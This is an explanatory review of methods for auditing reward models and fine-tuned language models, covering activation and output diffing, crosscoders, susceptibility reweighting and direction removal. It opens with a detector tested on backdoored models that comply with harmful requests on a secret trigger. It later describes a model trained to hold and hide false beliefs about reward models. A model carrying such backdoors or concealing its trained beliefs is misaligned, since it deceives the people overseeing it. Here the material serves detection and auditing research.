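The method was tested on language models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests when a secret trigger appears. In eight of nine setups, it flagged at least 93% of the responses to prompts with a trigger. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary texts.

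An open-ended audit of three instruction-tuned models, using a million conversations, found 26 directions related to emoji in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with one in OLMo 7B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also used emoji most often, in 50% of its replies to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

A missing direction is harder to interpret. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the samples from OLMo's fine-tuning data, but no direction in OLMo matched it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data on a topic may not be enough to change behavior. The method could also have missed a change, because it finds only behaviors that occur in the conversations the auditor supplies.

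### Comparing activations and outputs

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of fine-tuned and original models. Activations are the numbers that a model's layers compute as it reads a text. The researchers averaged the difference over the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts. They translated this average into related words, and also added it to the model's activations to see what the model would write.

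The 33 test models had all learned something narrow, such as false facts about baking. An AI agent with these results and five chances to question the models identified the general subject of the training for 91% of them. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 chances.

Ordinary chat training left few or no readable traces. Mixing unrelated text into narrow training also weakened its traces, and the agents generally failed when half the mixture was unrelated text. Typical preference datasets cover many subjects, so this method would probably reveal little about a reward model trained on them.

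Comparing outputs can work better on mixed data. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run a fine-tuned language model and its starting model on the same texts and list the tokens whose scores rise most often. They tried this method on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to believe 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, and then trained to hide those beliefs. The listed tokens related to at least a third of the claims. "Chocolate", for example, matched the claim that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate.

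An auditor can use a list of tokens to decide where to look, but the token "chocolate" alone doesn't show whether a model favors or disfavors chocolate. An ordinary reward model also has no layer that scores next tokens, so an auditor would have to adapt this method to use it there. The auditor can still compare weights or activations in the backbone, but the new head has no earlier version to compare it with.

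### Why these comparisons miss inherited values

Comparing a reward model before and after training won't reveal values that training left unchanged. This is clearest when the backbone is frozen. Subtracting the backbone's starting weights from its final weights gives exactly zero, even though every feature the model uses is inherited.

Crosscoders at least list the features that stay. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) sorts features with a ratio:

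R = ‖d_base‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

The two terms measure how strongly the feature contributes to each model's reconstructed activations. A score near 1 means the feature belongs mainly to the starting model, a score near 0 means it belongs mainly to the fine-tuned model, and 0.5 means both models share it. An inherited value would depend on features near 0.5, but so would grammar and most general knowledge, so the auditor would still have to find out which shared features affect the reward.

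If a comparison finds no trace of a leaning, that is only weak evidence that the leaning was inherited. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking a leaning is equally likely to be learned or inherited, and uses a method that detects a third of learned leanings and never flags an inherited one. If the method finds nothing, the chance that the leaning was learned falls only from 50% to 40%.

Comparing two starting models can reveal some of what a before-and-after comparison misses. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 100 million matched pairs of activations. It then tests relevant features by strengthening or weakening them and observing the model's behavior. An auditor could look for a feature that is linked to independence and present in only one of the models, then check whether reward models built on that model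 use it. This method would not reveal values that both starting models share.

### Tracing a leaning to particular comparisons

An auditor can also start from the feedback and ask which comparisons produced a leaning. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, did this for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on the Skywork comparisons. They sampled many sets of weights close to the trained ones and calculated each comparison's susceptibility:

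χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here φ is the loss on a set of test comparisons, ℓ is the loss on one training comparison, and L is the average training loss. If weights that fit the training comparison better also do better on the test comparisons, χ is negative, and giving that training comparison more influence should reduce the test loss.

They used these values to reweight the data against a bias towards long, formatted responses, then retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on test pairs in which the better response had the plainer style, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on pairs in which it had the more elaborate style. Overall accuracy barely changed.

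As a side effect, the retraining lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on one group of safety questions that a model should answer. Judging from the weights, the likely cause was a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. An ablation, which tests such an explanation directly by removing the intervention's effect on particular pairs, confirmed that this class largely accounted for the drop.

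The same reweighting also reduced the style bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion weights, but worked less well in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that the bias came partly from the comparisons and that the base model affected how much effect they had. However, the method can't trace anything to pretraining, because it only estimates the effect of changing the preference data. If no single comparison had much effect on a leaning, the leaning could be inherited, or many comparisons could each have strengthened it slightly.

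### What developers would need to disclose

The most useful disclosure is the exact starting checkpoint. Christian and colleagues could name a model family for each of the ten reward models they surveyed, but a family name such as "Gemma 2" or "Llama 3.1" doesn't show whether the starting checkpoint was the pretrained or the instruction-tuned version. Malik and colleagues found that this choice also affects the finished reward model.

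A reward model can also go through more than one round of preference training. For example, the two Ray2333 models in the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" learned first from a large mixture of datasets and then from the Skywork data. An auditor who knew only about the second round would mistake the effects of the first for values inherited from the language model.

To repeat the training, an auditor would also need the comparisons in their original order, the learning rate, the number of steps, any LoRA settings, and the random seed for the head. The developer should state who or what labeled the comparisons, since labels from another reward model can carry that model's leanings. Early checkpoints would let the auditor see when a leaning appeared without repeating the run. Christian and colleagues have published their code and the checkpoints from their training runs, so other researchers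 can try new probes on those checkpoints.

Pretraining data would also explain why the starting model had the leaning. Without this data, an auditor can show that a leaning came from Llama's weights but can't trace it to particular text. Fine-tuning data is useful in the same way. Zhong and Raghunathan could compare OLMo's directions with its training data because that data is public.

If a developer won't release the weights or comparisons, it could run the five tests itself and let an auditor choose the probes. The auditor would then have to trust the developer's account of how it trained each version.

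### Fixing a bias without tracing it

All this work may be unnecessary if the aim is to stop a reward model from scoring harmful responses highly. Fein and colleagues reduced several biases without investigating their origin. To find the direction for length, they subtracted the average features of concise answers from those of verbose ones and scaled the result to length 1. They then removed that direction, p, from the features of every response:

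h′ = h − (p · h) p

Suppose the features of a verbose answer have a component of 4 along p, those of a concise answer have a component of 1, and the head multiplies this component by 0.5. The component then adds 2 points to the verbose answer's reward and 0.5 points to the concise answer's. Removing the component eliminates this 1.5-point advantage, whether it came from pretraining or from labelers.

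When five reward models chose among 64 answers to each math problem, the length correction reduced the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007. The accuracy of the chosen answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Applying the corrections for length, position and uncertainty together lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Other methods also don't require knowing where a bias came from. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses features linked to style while the reward model runs. Across six models, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on test pairs where style favors the worse response. *BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts the reward head for each new dataset, using only the responses and their scores. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six possible biases from 50 scored pairs, including a preference for prestigious-sounding language,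 and used the biases it found to build new training data.

These results are a good reason to try a direct fix first, at least for biases in style. They are weaker evidence about values such as agency and communion, which may not correspond to a single direction that can be removed. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong answers without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. A fix may also work on the auditor's probes but not on other responses.

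Tracing where a leaning came from is more useful when a fix fails or a developer is about to train another model. If the leaning came from the feedback, the developer can change the comparisons and keep the same base model. If it came from the starting weights, new comparisons on other subjects may not remove it, and an edit to the old reward head won't carry over to the new model's reward head.
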